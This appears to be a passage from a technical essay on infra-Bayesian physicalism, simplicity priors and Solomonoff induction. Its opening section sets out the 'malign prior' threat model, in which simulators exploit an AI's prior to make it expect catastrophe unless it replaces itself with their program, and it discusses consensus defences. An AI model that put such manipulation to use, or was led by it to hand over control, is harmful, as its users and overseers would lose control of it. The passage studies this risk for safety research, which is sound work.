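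Suppose the laws of our universe take P bits and the AI's bridge rule takes b bits, so the true hypothesis has a length of P + b. The simulation hypothesis needs A bits for the simulators' own laws and about P bits to specify which universe they are simulating. It also needs c bits to locate their recorded results and m bits to specify when the simulation departs from reality. It is shorter than the true hypothesis if

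A + c + m < b.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) likewise reduces the question to whether the simulators' laws are more complex than a pointer to our planet and the predictor on it.

Nobody knows the actual values, but suppose b is 1,000, A is 500, c is 300 and m is 100. The simulation hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter than the truth, so the AI considers it 2^100 times as likely. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the simulators intervene, so no earlier observation changes these odds. At a crucial moment, the simulators might make the AI expect something terrible to happen unless it replaces itself with a program of their choice. The AI would discover that this was false only after the replacement had taken control.

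The bound on log loss allows this. When the AI observes something that the simulation ruled out, it loses about 100 bits on a single forecast and then returns to the true hypothesis. The bound permits a total loss of P + 1,000 bits. The simulators may not even need the AI to make a false forecast about anything it observes. If they threaten to punish every departure from a certain policy, and the AI never departs from that policy, the AI never tests the threat.

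The problem may not be specific to Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), argues that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Kosoy likewise expects the problem to affect any powerful Cartesian agent that prefers simple hypotheses and can work out which universes are likely to contain simulators and what those simulators want.

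Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument because if a sound prior gives simulators substantial weight, then so should we. Wyeth came to find it more convincing because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer. Its observations might as well have come from inside a star, so it assigns a low prior probability to their coming from a robot, and simulators would explain why they do. Wyeth compares this to arguing that since you are a conscious being and not a rock, a conscious being probably created the universe and takes an interest in you.

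Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Simulators in different universes might want different things, and their influences might cancel out. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer over time, so the AI should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, although this could take many years.

If hypotheses need no bridge rules, the true hypothesis takes only P bits, while the simulation hypothesis still needs A and m in addition to P. In the example, the true hypothesis is now 600 bits shorter. But if a physicalist machine has to describe the agent's computer to link it to the table, part of b must be added back.

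Even without bridge rules, a simulation hypothesis could compete with the true laws by explaining features of our physics that those laws leave unexplained. For example, simulators might have a reason to prefer universes where the fine-structure constant has the value we measure. Kosoy thinks an agent should take such an explanation seriously because it would be evidence for a simulation.

Kosoy and Appel hope that physicalist agents can defend themselves by consensus, acting only if all hypotheses with significant weight agree. If the agent ignores hypotheses with less than a billionth of the total weight, this works as long as the true hypothesis is no more than about 30 bits longer than its rivals. If it is 100 bits longer, the agent ignores it. Lowering the threshold to 2^(−100) would include so many hypotheses that they would rarely all agree, so the agent could hardly ever act.

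In a discussion with Kosoy, a critic doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough to bring the true hypothesis within 30 bits. Kosoy asked in reply what simulators could explain about the laws of physics that it does not. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, but nobody has proved that the gap is small.

Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, so an AI would believe in simulators only if its users had reason to believe in them too. Robert Aumann proved that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. But as Kosoy explained to Filan, Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each defines its prior from its own point of view. A more direct defence would be to exclude simulation hypotheses from the prior. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, calls this an "atheist prior" and warns that it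 might be very difficult to construct.

### How many copies

A physicalist agent ignores how many copies of itself a world contains. Kosoy defended this by arguing that nobody can say exactly when two copies become one, or whether a computer with thicker wires contains more copies. Filan mentioned the opposing view that if one possible universe contains ten people just like you and another contains one, you are ten times as likely to be in the first.

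The thick-wire argument shows that the number of copies is sometimes vague, but it is clear in other cases, such as a thousand servers in a thousand cities. The universal prior can handle the vague cases without counting copies. Each bridge rule that yields the right observations adds some weight, and a thicker wire has more places to read those observations from. The increase is usually modest, because each further place generally takes a longer description and so carries less weight. Wyeth makes a similar point about simulators, who do not make their hypothesis a trillion times more likely by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

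In a very large universe, an agent that ignores how many copies of it exist can fail to learn from its measurements. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a constant of nature is 1 or 2, and has an instrument that is right 99.9% of the time. The universe contains a vast number of copies of the agent, each with its own instrument. If the constant is 1, nearly all copies read 1, but some have faulty instruments and read 2. If the constant is 2, the proportions are reversed. Either way, the world runs the agent's program on both readings. A selfish physicalist agent ignores the number of copies, so its reading gives it no evidence about the constant. An agent that counts copies gets odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the value it reads.

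Hypotheses about such universes usually have little influence on which policy an agent chooses, so they don't distort decisions about smaller worlds. But this doesn't help an agent that lives in a very large universe.

Quantum mechanics raises the same difficulty if, as in the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of an experiment occurs. Kosoy described to Filan a preliminary physicalist account that avoids this. In it, every measurable quantity has a single value, with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis leaves open how the values of different quantities are correlated. By the monotonicity principle, the worst case is that the universe runs as few computations as possible. In an ordinary experiment, it then runs the agent seeing only one outcome. The account would remove the copies that quantum branching creates, but not those in a universe that is very large.

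A physicalist agent can distinguish copies whose experiences differ. If a thousand copies wake up in numbered rooms and each sees its number, they have a thousand different histories, and a loss function can depend on all of them. But the agent still has no probabilities for which number it will see. Kosoy and Appel suggest that beings like us, who may not be perfect physicalists, might need to supplement a physicalist hypothesis with a theory that predicts which of several copies they will be. Such a theory would partly serve as a bridge rule, and a simplicity prior would have to penalize its length.

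## Reference machines, computability and rival ways to specify the prior

Kosoy has called finding the "ultimate prior" for general intelligence a big open problem. The choice of prior matters a great deal for a physicalist agent. Kosoy told Filan that adding physicalism is similar to having a better prior, and that one can study many other questions about agents without physicalism, such as how they reason about each other's source code.

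A good simplicity prior should depend as little as possible on the language used to measure simplicity. A computer should be able to use it, at least approximately, and an agent that uses it should learn. Solomonoff's prior has well-known difficulties with the first two requirements, and priors based on oracle machines share most of them.

### The choice of machine

The length of a description depends on the universal machine that reads it. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

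|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V, can be put in front of the shortest program for x on V. The result produces x on U and is longer by the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. An interpreter that makes V behave like U does the same in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

So the universal priors for U and V dominate each other. If c is 100, their total log losses on any sequence differ by at most about 100 bits. That difference is very small over a million observations, but it can determine every forecast in the first ten.

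*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a basic instruction for switching after ten symbols, the second program could be shorter, and the prior would then predict a one. The invariance theorem gives no reason to prefer Python to such a language. Neth calls the machine for this language "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise.

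Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero. But if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose two machines for which its complexities differ by any amount.

For finite lists of hypotheses, *The Wrong Razor* (2026) similarly shows that any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. One such code gives a hypothesis of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the codewords have 1, 3 and 4 bits, so the simplicity weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. Anyone who considers a strange hypothesis likely can therefore choose a code in which it is simple.

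The usual reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering once enough data have arrived. Neth cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about priors that are mutually absolutely continuous, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same events. As two such priors learn from the same observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event goes to zero with probability one. The normalized universal priors for different machines meet this condition because they dominate each other. The theorem allows exceptions with probability zero, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

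### What the data never settle

The invariance theorem carries over to oracle machines. An interpreter can pass each question on to the oracle and return the answer, so a program written for V still expresses the same set of distributions when it runs on U. The weight of a hypothesis changes by at most a constant factor. A policy's total loss is a weighted sum over hypotheses, so if no loss is negative, it also changes by at most that factor:

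2^(−c) L_V(π) ≤ L_U(π) ≤ 2^c L_V(π).

Here c includes a correction for normalizing the weights. Kosoy and Appel do not state this bound, but it follows from their definition of the total loss, because they apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately.

This bound is much weaker than the one for log loss because it multiplies the loss instead of adding to it. Even a small c can change which policy is best. Suppose U gives hypothesis A a weight of 0.8 and hypothesis B a weight of 0.2, while V does the reverse, so that each weight differs by two bits. One policy loses 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B, and another loses 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. The first policy has the lower expected loss with U's weights (0.28 against 0.42), but the second has the lower expected loss with V's (0.18 against 0.52).

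If the agent can find out whether A or B is true without losing anything, the weights don't matter. But some physicalist hypotheses differ only in which programs run, and nothing the agent could ever observe would tell them apart, so their weights can still matter. This doesn't happen with Solomonoff's prior, because two programs that give every stream the same probability make the same predictions however the weight is divided between them.

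For example, suppose an agent loses 1 if nothing runs the program r, and loses 0.1 if it runs r itself. Under hypothesis A, a distant part of the universe already runs r. Under hypothesis B, nothing out there depends on r's output, so in the worst case nothing runs it. The agent should run r if B's weight is above 0.1. Suppose B's description is three bits shorter than A's on U but four bits longer on V. Then B's weight is 8/9 under U, so the agent runs r, and 1/17 under V, so it does not. Because the agent will never observe that distant part of the universe, no later observation can correct this difference.

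Any agent that cares about things it cannot observe has this problem to some extent. It is more serious for physicalist agents because their losses are defined by which computations run anywhere in the universe. The same problem arises if the loss depends on the outputs that the tables list for programs that never halt.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also compares single distributions. The worst-case guarantee for a set of distributions does not require an agent's forecasts to converge, so it can hold for two agents who continue to disagree.

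### Neth's dilemma

People usually answer the objection that the universal prior is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. For example, a program can search for descriptions of a string for a limited time and use the shortest one it finds. As the time limit rises, the length of that description approaches the string's true complexity. Neth argues that this reply undermines the earlier reply about convergence.

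A usable approximation must be a computable probability distribution. By Putnam's argument, every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They are then no longer mutually absolutely continuous, so they are not guaranteed to converge.

In Neth's simplest case, a prior P treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin, and so gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros. A second prior Q gives this run a probability of 1/2 and otherwise agrees with P. If only zeros appear, the probability that the next bit is zero stays at 1/2 under P but approaches 1 under Q. The probability that a one will eventually appear stays at 1 under P but approaches 0 under Q. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that whenever one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it gives a positive probability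 to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would rule out some computable patterns from the start, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth concludes that the prior's defenders must give up either convergence or any practical use.

The disagreement may be limited in practice. If two approximations include every short, fast program, both will learn any pattern that such a program can produce. They can still disagree about patterns that take longer to compute, including those built from their own forecasts. And an agent with limited computing power may encounter many of these patterns in a world that contains other such agents.

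### Why no predictor is universal

Sterkenburg draws a more general conclusion from the same kind of argument. A universal predictor should be computable and learn every computable pattern, but Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can do both. Solomonoff's move to semimeasures does not fully escape the argument, because a program can approximate the universal prior's probabilities for whole strings from below but cannot approximate its forecasts in this way.

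To prove this, suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. We could then print 1s until its estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, print one 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of 1s ends, because a predictor that learns every computable sequence must give another 1 a probability above one half once the run is long enough. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, so it never learns the sequence.

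The forecasts are therefore only limit computable. If we allowed all limit-computable predictors, we could repeat Putnam's original argument with a halting oracle. Sterkenburg notes that these two arguments rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of computability too.

Approximating the forecasts does not help much either, because someone has to decide when an estimate is good enough to use. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal, and if no program can make it, the predictor cannot be used. Sterkenburg argues that if the two conditions are both really requirements, there is no universal method of prediction. He is replying to those who would say that Solomonoff found the best compromise between them.

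This also weakens the claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. The proof that the universal prior learns every computable pattern uses only dominance, which holds for any positive weights. The same class of priors also results when a program's random bits come from a biased coin. If the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while an equally long program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion. The preference for short programs is therefore only one way of describing these priors, and the theory does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

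Sterkenburg is equally sceptical of treating the universal prior as a standard that practical methods should approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate the universal prior rules out none of them.

One can reply that the weights determine how quickly an agent learns, even if they don't determine what it eventually learns. If a hypothesis has weight w, the agent's log loss is at most −log₂ w bits more than it would be if the agent had predicted with that hypothesis from the start. Since the weights add up to at most one, this bound can be ten bits or less for at most 1,024 hypotheses. An agent will learn faster if its language gives short descriptions to the regularities of its world. But whether a language does this depends on the world, so the choice of language is an assumption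 about the world. Sterkenburg holds that every usable learning method must make such assumptions, and that it is better to examine them than to look for a method without any.

### What changes with an open oracle

Most of these criticisms apply to the prior built from oracle machines, which also has its own form of uncomputability. In Kosoy's older post, a program qualifies only if it halts with probability one whatever the oracle answers, and no algorithm can list all such programs. If one could, setting every oracle answer to no would give a list of all computable probability measures, which Putnam's argument rules out.

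The qualifying programs include every program that never queries the oracle, so they cover every computable way of generating observations. A computable agent therefore cannot learn all the hypotheses in the prior. Sterkenburg's criticism of Occam's razor applies here too, because the counterpart of dominance for worst-case losses also holds for any positive weights.

Sterkenburg asks why someone who has already given up on computability should prefer semimeasures to a plain mixture of all computable measures, which is easier to interpret. Kosoy's halting condition avoids this oddity. Kosoy's older prior resembles the plain mixture, but with sets of measures in place of single measures.

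The open oracle is most useful when the prior is no longer universal. Suppose an agent considers only programs that run faster than it does, and its world contains a computer that is faster still. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, all of them may be false. With an open oracle, a hypothesis can leave the fast computer's output unspecified and still be right about everything else.

This also makes Neth's dilemma less damaging. Two agents with different bounded priors may learn different rules and never agree, but neither needs to be confidently wrong. In Neth's example, an agent that relies on P will accept slightly favourable bets on a 1 forever and lose every one. An agent whose only hypothesis leaves all the bits open will decline these bets, so it loses nothing even though it hasn't learned the pattern.

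### What a bounded prior costs

Bounding the prior makes it computable, but using it may still be impractical. In an older post, Kosoy suggests limiting each machine's resources but does not calculate how much computation the resulting prior would require. Trying every string of up to 50 bits as a program, for a million steps each, would take about 2 × 10^21 steps, and each additional bit of length doubles this. An open oracle requires more computation because the agent needs the worst case over all possible answers. A machine that makes 20 yes-or-no queries can receive more than a million different sequences of answers.

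A physicalist agent also has to apply the bridge transform, whose definition refers to every set α of tables and every function s that replaces tables with other tables. The number of such sets and functions grows extremely fast. The table below assumes that each program outputs 0 or 1.

| Programs in R | Tables in Γ | Possible sets α | Functions s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
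| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | about 10^3082 |

These figures rule out only the most direct calculation. The answer is obvious from the structure of some hypotheses, such as one in which a screen always shows a program's output. But Kosoy and Appel leave the computational complexity of the transform open, so it is unknown whether any broad class of physicalist hypotheses requires little enough computation to be usable.

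### What physicalist agents can learn

A regret bound is an upper limit on an agent's regret. As of 2021, Kosoy and Appel had not proved one for physicalist agents, and they listed regret bounds among the results that still needed more formal work.

In the year after the 2021 article, Kosoy worked mainly on regret bounds for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payouts. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proves bounds for problems where each option has a set of possible distributions. The agents in these problems are Cartesian, and none of their choices does lasting damage.

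Lasting damage is the main obstacle to a general result. Suppose pressing a button destroys everything under hypothesis A, and not pressing it destroys everything under hypothesis B. If the agent gets no other evidence about which is true, every policy has high regret under at least one of them. A prior that contains every describable hypothesis contains many such pairs, so no agent can have low regret under every hypothesis.

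Kosoy has therefore sketched a criterion that requires the agent to learn only about mathematics. The agent has three parts: a simulator that runs computations, a learner that chooses which ones to run, and a controller that deals with the outside world. In the training phase, the learner experiments with the simulator and then writes a program for the controller to run in the deployment phase.

The agent has a fixed prior ξ about the physical world, which says, for each table of program outputs, which facts about programs the world may encode. It also has a class of hypotheses about the table itself, and these are what it should learn. Let τ be the length of the training phase, ℓ(τ) the agent's expected loss after training of this length, and ℓ*(τ) the lowest expected loss it could achieve by acting differently from that point on. For every hypothesis Θ in the class, the criterion is roughly

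Σ ℓ(τ) ≤ Σ [ℓ*(τ) + q(τ) ε(Θ, N)],

with both sums running over all τ below N. Here q(τ) is the worst-case probability that the world contains a copy of the agent that has followed its procedure up to τ, and ε is an allowance for errors that must go to zero as N grows. Including q means that the agent has to do well even in worlds where it is unlikely to exist.

The learner must be able to randomize. If it always tested a program on the same inputs, the worst case would be a program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The criterion also ignores side effects of running computations on the simulator, since an agent that took these into account could not experiment freely.

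Kosoy doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt. A hypothesis that specifies how long such a program takes to finish is false. If a hypothesis gives no time limit, no amount of training is certain to be enough to test it.

This criterion defines what learning would mean, but no theorem yet shows that any algorithm meets it. Kosoy expects ε to depend on the complexity of Θ and on the computing power needed to test it, but gives no formula. The criterion also takes ξ, the prior about physics, as given. An agent that met the criterion would plan almost as well as ξ allows, so if a different reference machine led to a different ξ, better mathematics would not remove the difference.

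### Measuring length from the agent's code

Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of a hypothesis Θ relative to the agent's source code G. This gives K(Θ | G), the length of the shortest program that produces Θ when given G as input. The definition is circular, because the agent's code contains the prior and the prior refers to the code. Kosoy and Appel think that quining can probably resolve this.

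This version loses one of the main advantages of physicalism. A hypothesis in which physics changes once someone covers the camera would no longer have to describe the agent's program, so the exception might add only about 20 bits, as it does for a Cartesian agent. Kosoy and Appel therefore propose this prior as a possible way to make Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists.

It also makes the prior depend on who is using it. For two agents with codes G and G′,

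K(Θ | G) ≤ K(Θ | G′) + K(G′ | G) + c,

so their priors are close if each code is easy to describe given the other. If the codes have little in common, the priors can differ by thousands of bits. An agent whose code happens to contain a description of some bizarre physics would consider that physics simple. This would make it harder to show that an AI and its users come to agree, which Kosoy and Appel consider important for safety.

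### Leaving out the physical states

A reader of the 2021 article asked what the set Φ of physical states contributes, since the agent discards it before calculating its losses. Kosoy replied that the right prior is arguably the bridge transform of a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. But a simplicity prior placed directly on beliefs about pairs (y, α), allowing only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged, might be about the same.

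To apply the transform to such a belief, one treats α itself as the physical state. Kosoy and Appel proved that if a belief already came from the transform, applying the transform again leaves it unchanged. The beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged are therefore exactly those that physicalist hypotheses can produce.

The weights should also be similar, as long as the language can express what the transform produces. We can turn a description of a physicalist hypothesis into a description of the resulting belief by adding a fixed-length program that carries out the transform. Conversely, a belief about pairs (y, α) is already a physicalist hypothesis with α as the physical state. Each prior therefore gives a belief at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the other does. We ignored running time here, so the weights could be very different under a bounded prior.

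Kosoy's later sketch of an oracle prior follows this approach for the version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. A machine M can query two tables, the correct table y and another table y′, and decides whether y′ belongs to α. It may answer no only if it has queried both tables about the same program and received different outputs. M must therefore answer yes when the two tables are identical, so α always contains the correct table.

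To express the hypothesis that the world runs r, M looks up r in both tables and answers no if the outputs differ. If M does this only when a coin lands heads, and answers yes on tails, it expresses the hypothesis that the world runs r with probability one half. The result may violate the theory's other conditions, but Kosoy notes that it always has a unique smallest extension that satisfies them.

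This might help with a difficulty in the construction with physical states, where M could not easily compute how a program T that computes physics depends on the agent's program. In Kosoy's sketch, M could specify that the world runs T. The relation between T and the agent's program is a mathematical fact, which the agent could try to learn by experimenting on its computer. But a short physical theory may not have an equally short description in terms of which programs run, and Kosoy acknowledged that specifying the ultimate prior might require Φ after all.

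### A language built from automata

Oracle machines can express a very wide range of hypotheses, but this makes the hypotheses hard to learn. In 2023 Kosoy sketched a more restricted language for hypotheses about computations, based on finite automata. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. Some hypotheses of this kind can be learned efficiently.

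Programs are often easier to represent as trees than as strings. A tree automaton starts at the ends of the branches and works towards the root. For instance, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" can determine that (3 + 5) × 7 is even without calculating it. It labels all three numbers odd, the sum even, and therefore the product even.

Simple tree automata handle uncertainty badly when a program uses the same calculation twice. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether f(5) is even or odd, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The sum f(5) + f(5) is always even, but an automaton that treats the two copies of f(5) as independent gives an even sum a probability of 1/2. Kosoy's language avoids this mistake by storing the results of earlier random choices, so that identical calculations get identical results.

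The language also lets us build large automata by connecting small ones, which can make descriptions much shorter. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a string of bits repeats with a period of 20 has to store the first 20 bits, which requires more than a million states. We can instead use 20 automata with only a few dozen states each, and accept the string if all of them accept it. Each one starts at a different position and checks that every twentieth bit from there is the same. A simplicity prior based on this language would give such a pattern far more weight than a prior based on complete tables of states.

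Kosoy also allows automata that build and run other automata. Without further limits, these can simulate any Turing machine, which brings back the problems the language was meant to avoid. One remedy is to limit how many levels deep this chain of automata building automata can go.

The language is still incomplete. Kosoy says it can be extended from single distributions to sets, but does not give the details. The mathematician David Jaz Myers found an error in the part that connects automata to one another, and Kosoy thinks the error can probably be fixed. It is also unknown which versions of the language allow efficient learning.

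*Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops another of Kosoy's ideas, a formal logic for expressing infra-Bayesian beliefs. Some operations the logic requires are not continuous, so a small change in a belief can have a large effect on the result. The article considers several mathematical settings for interpreting the logic, but none of them works.
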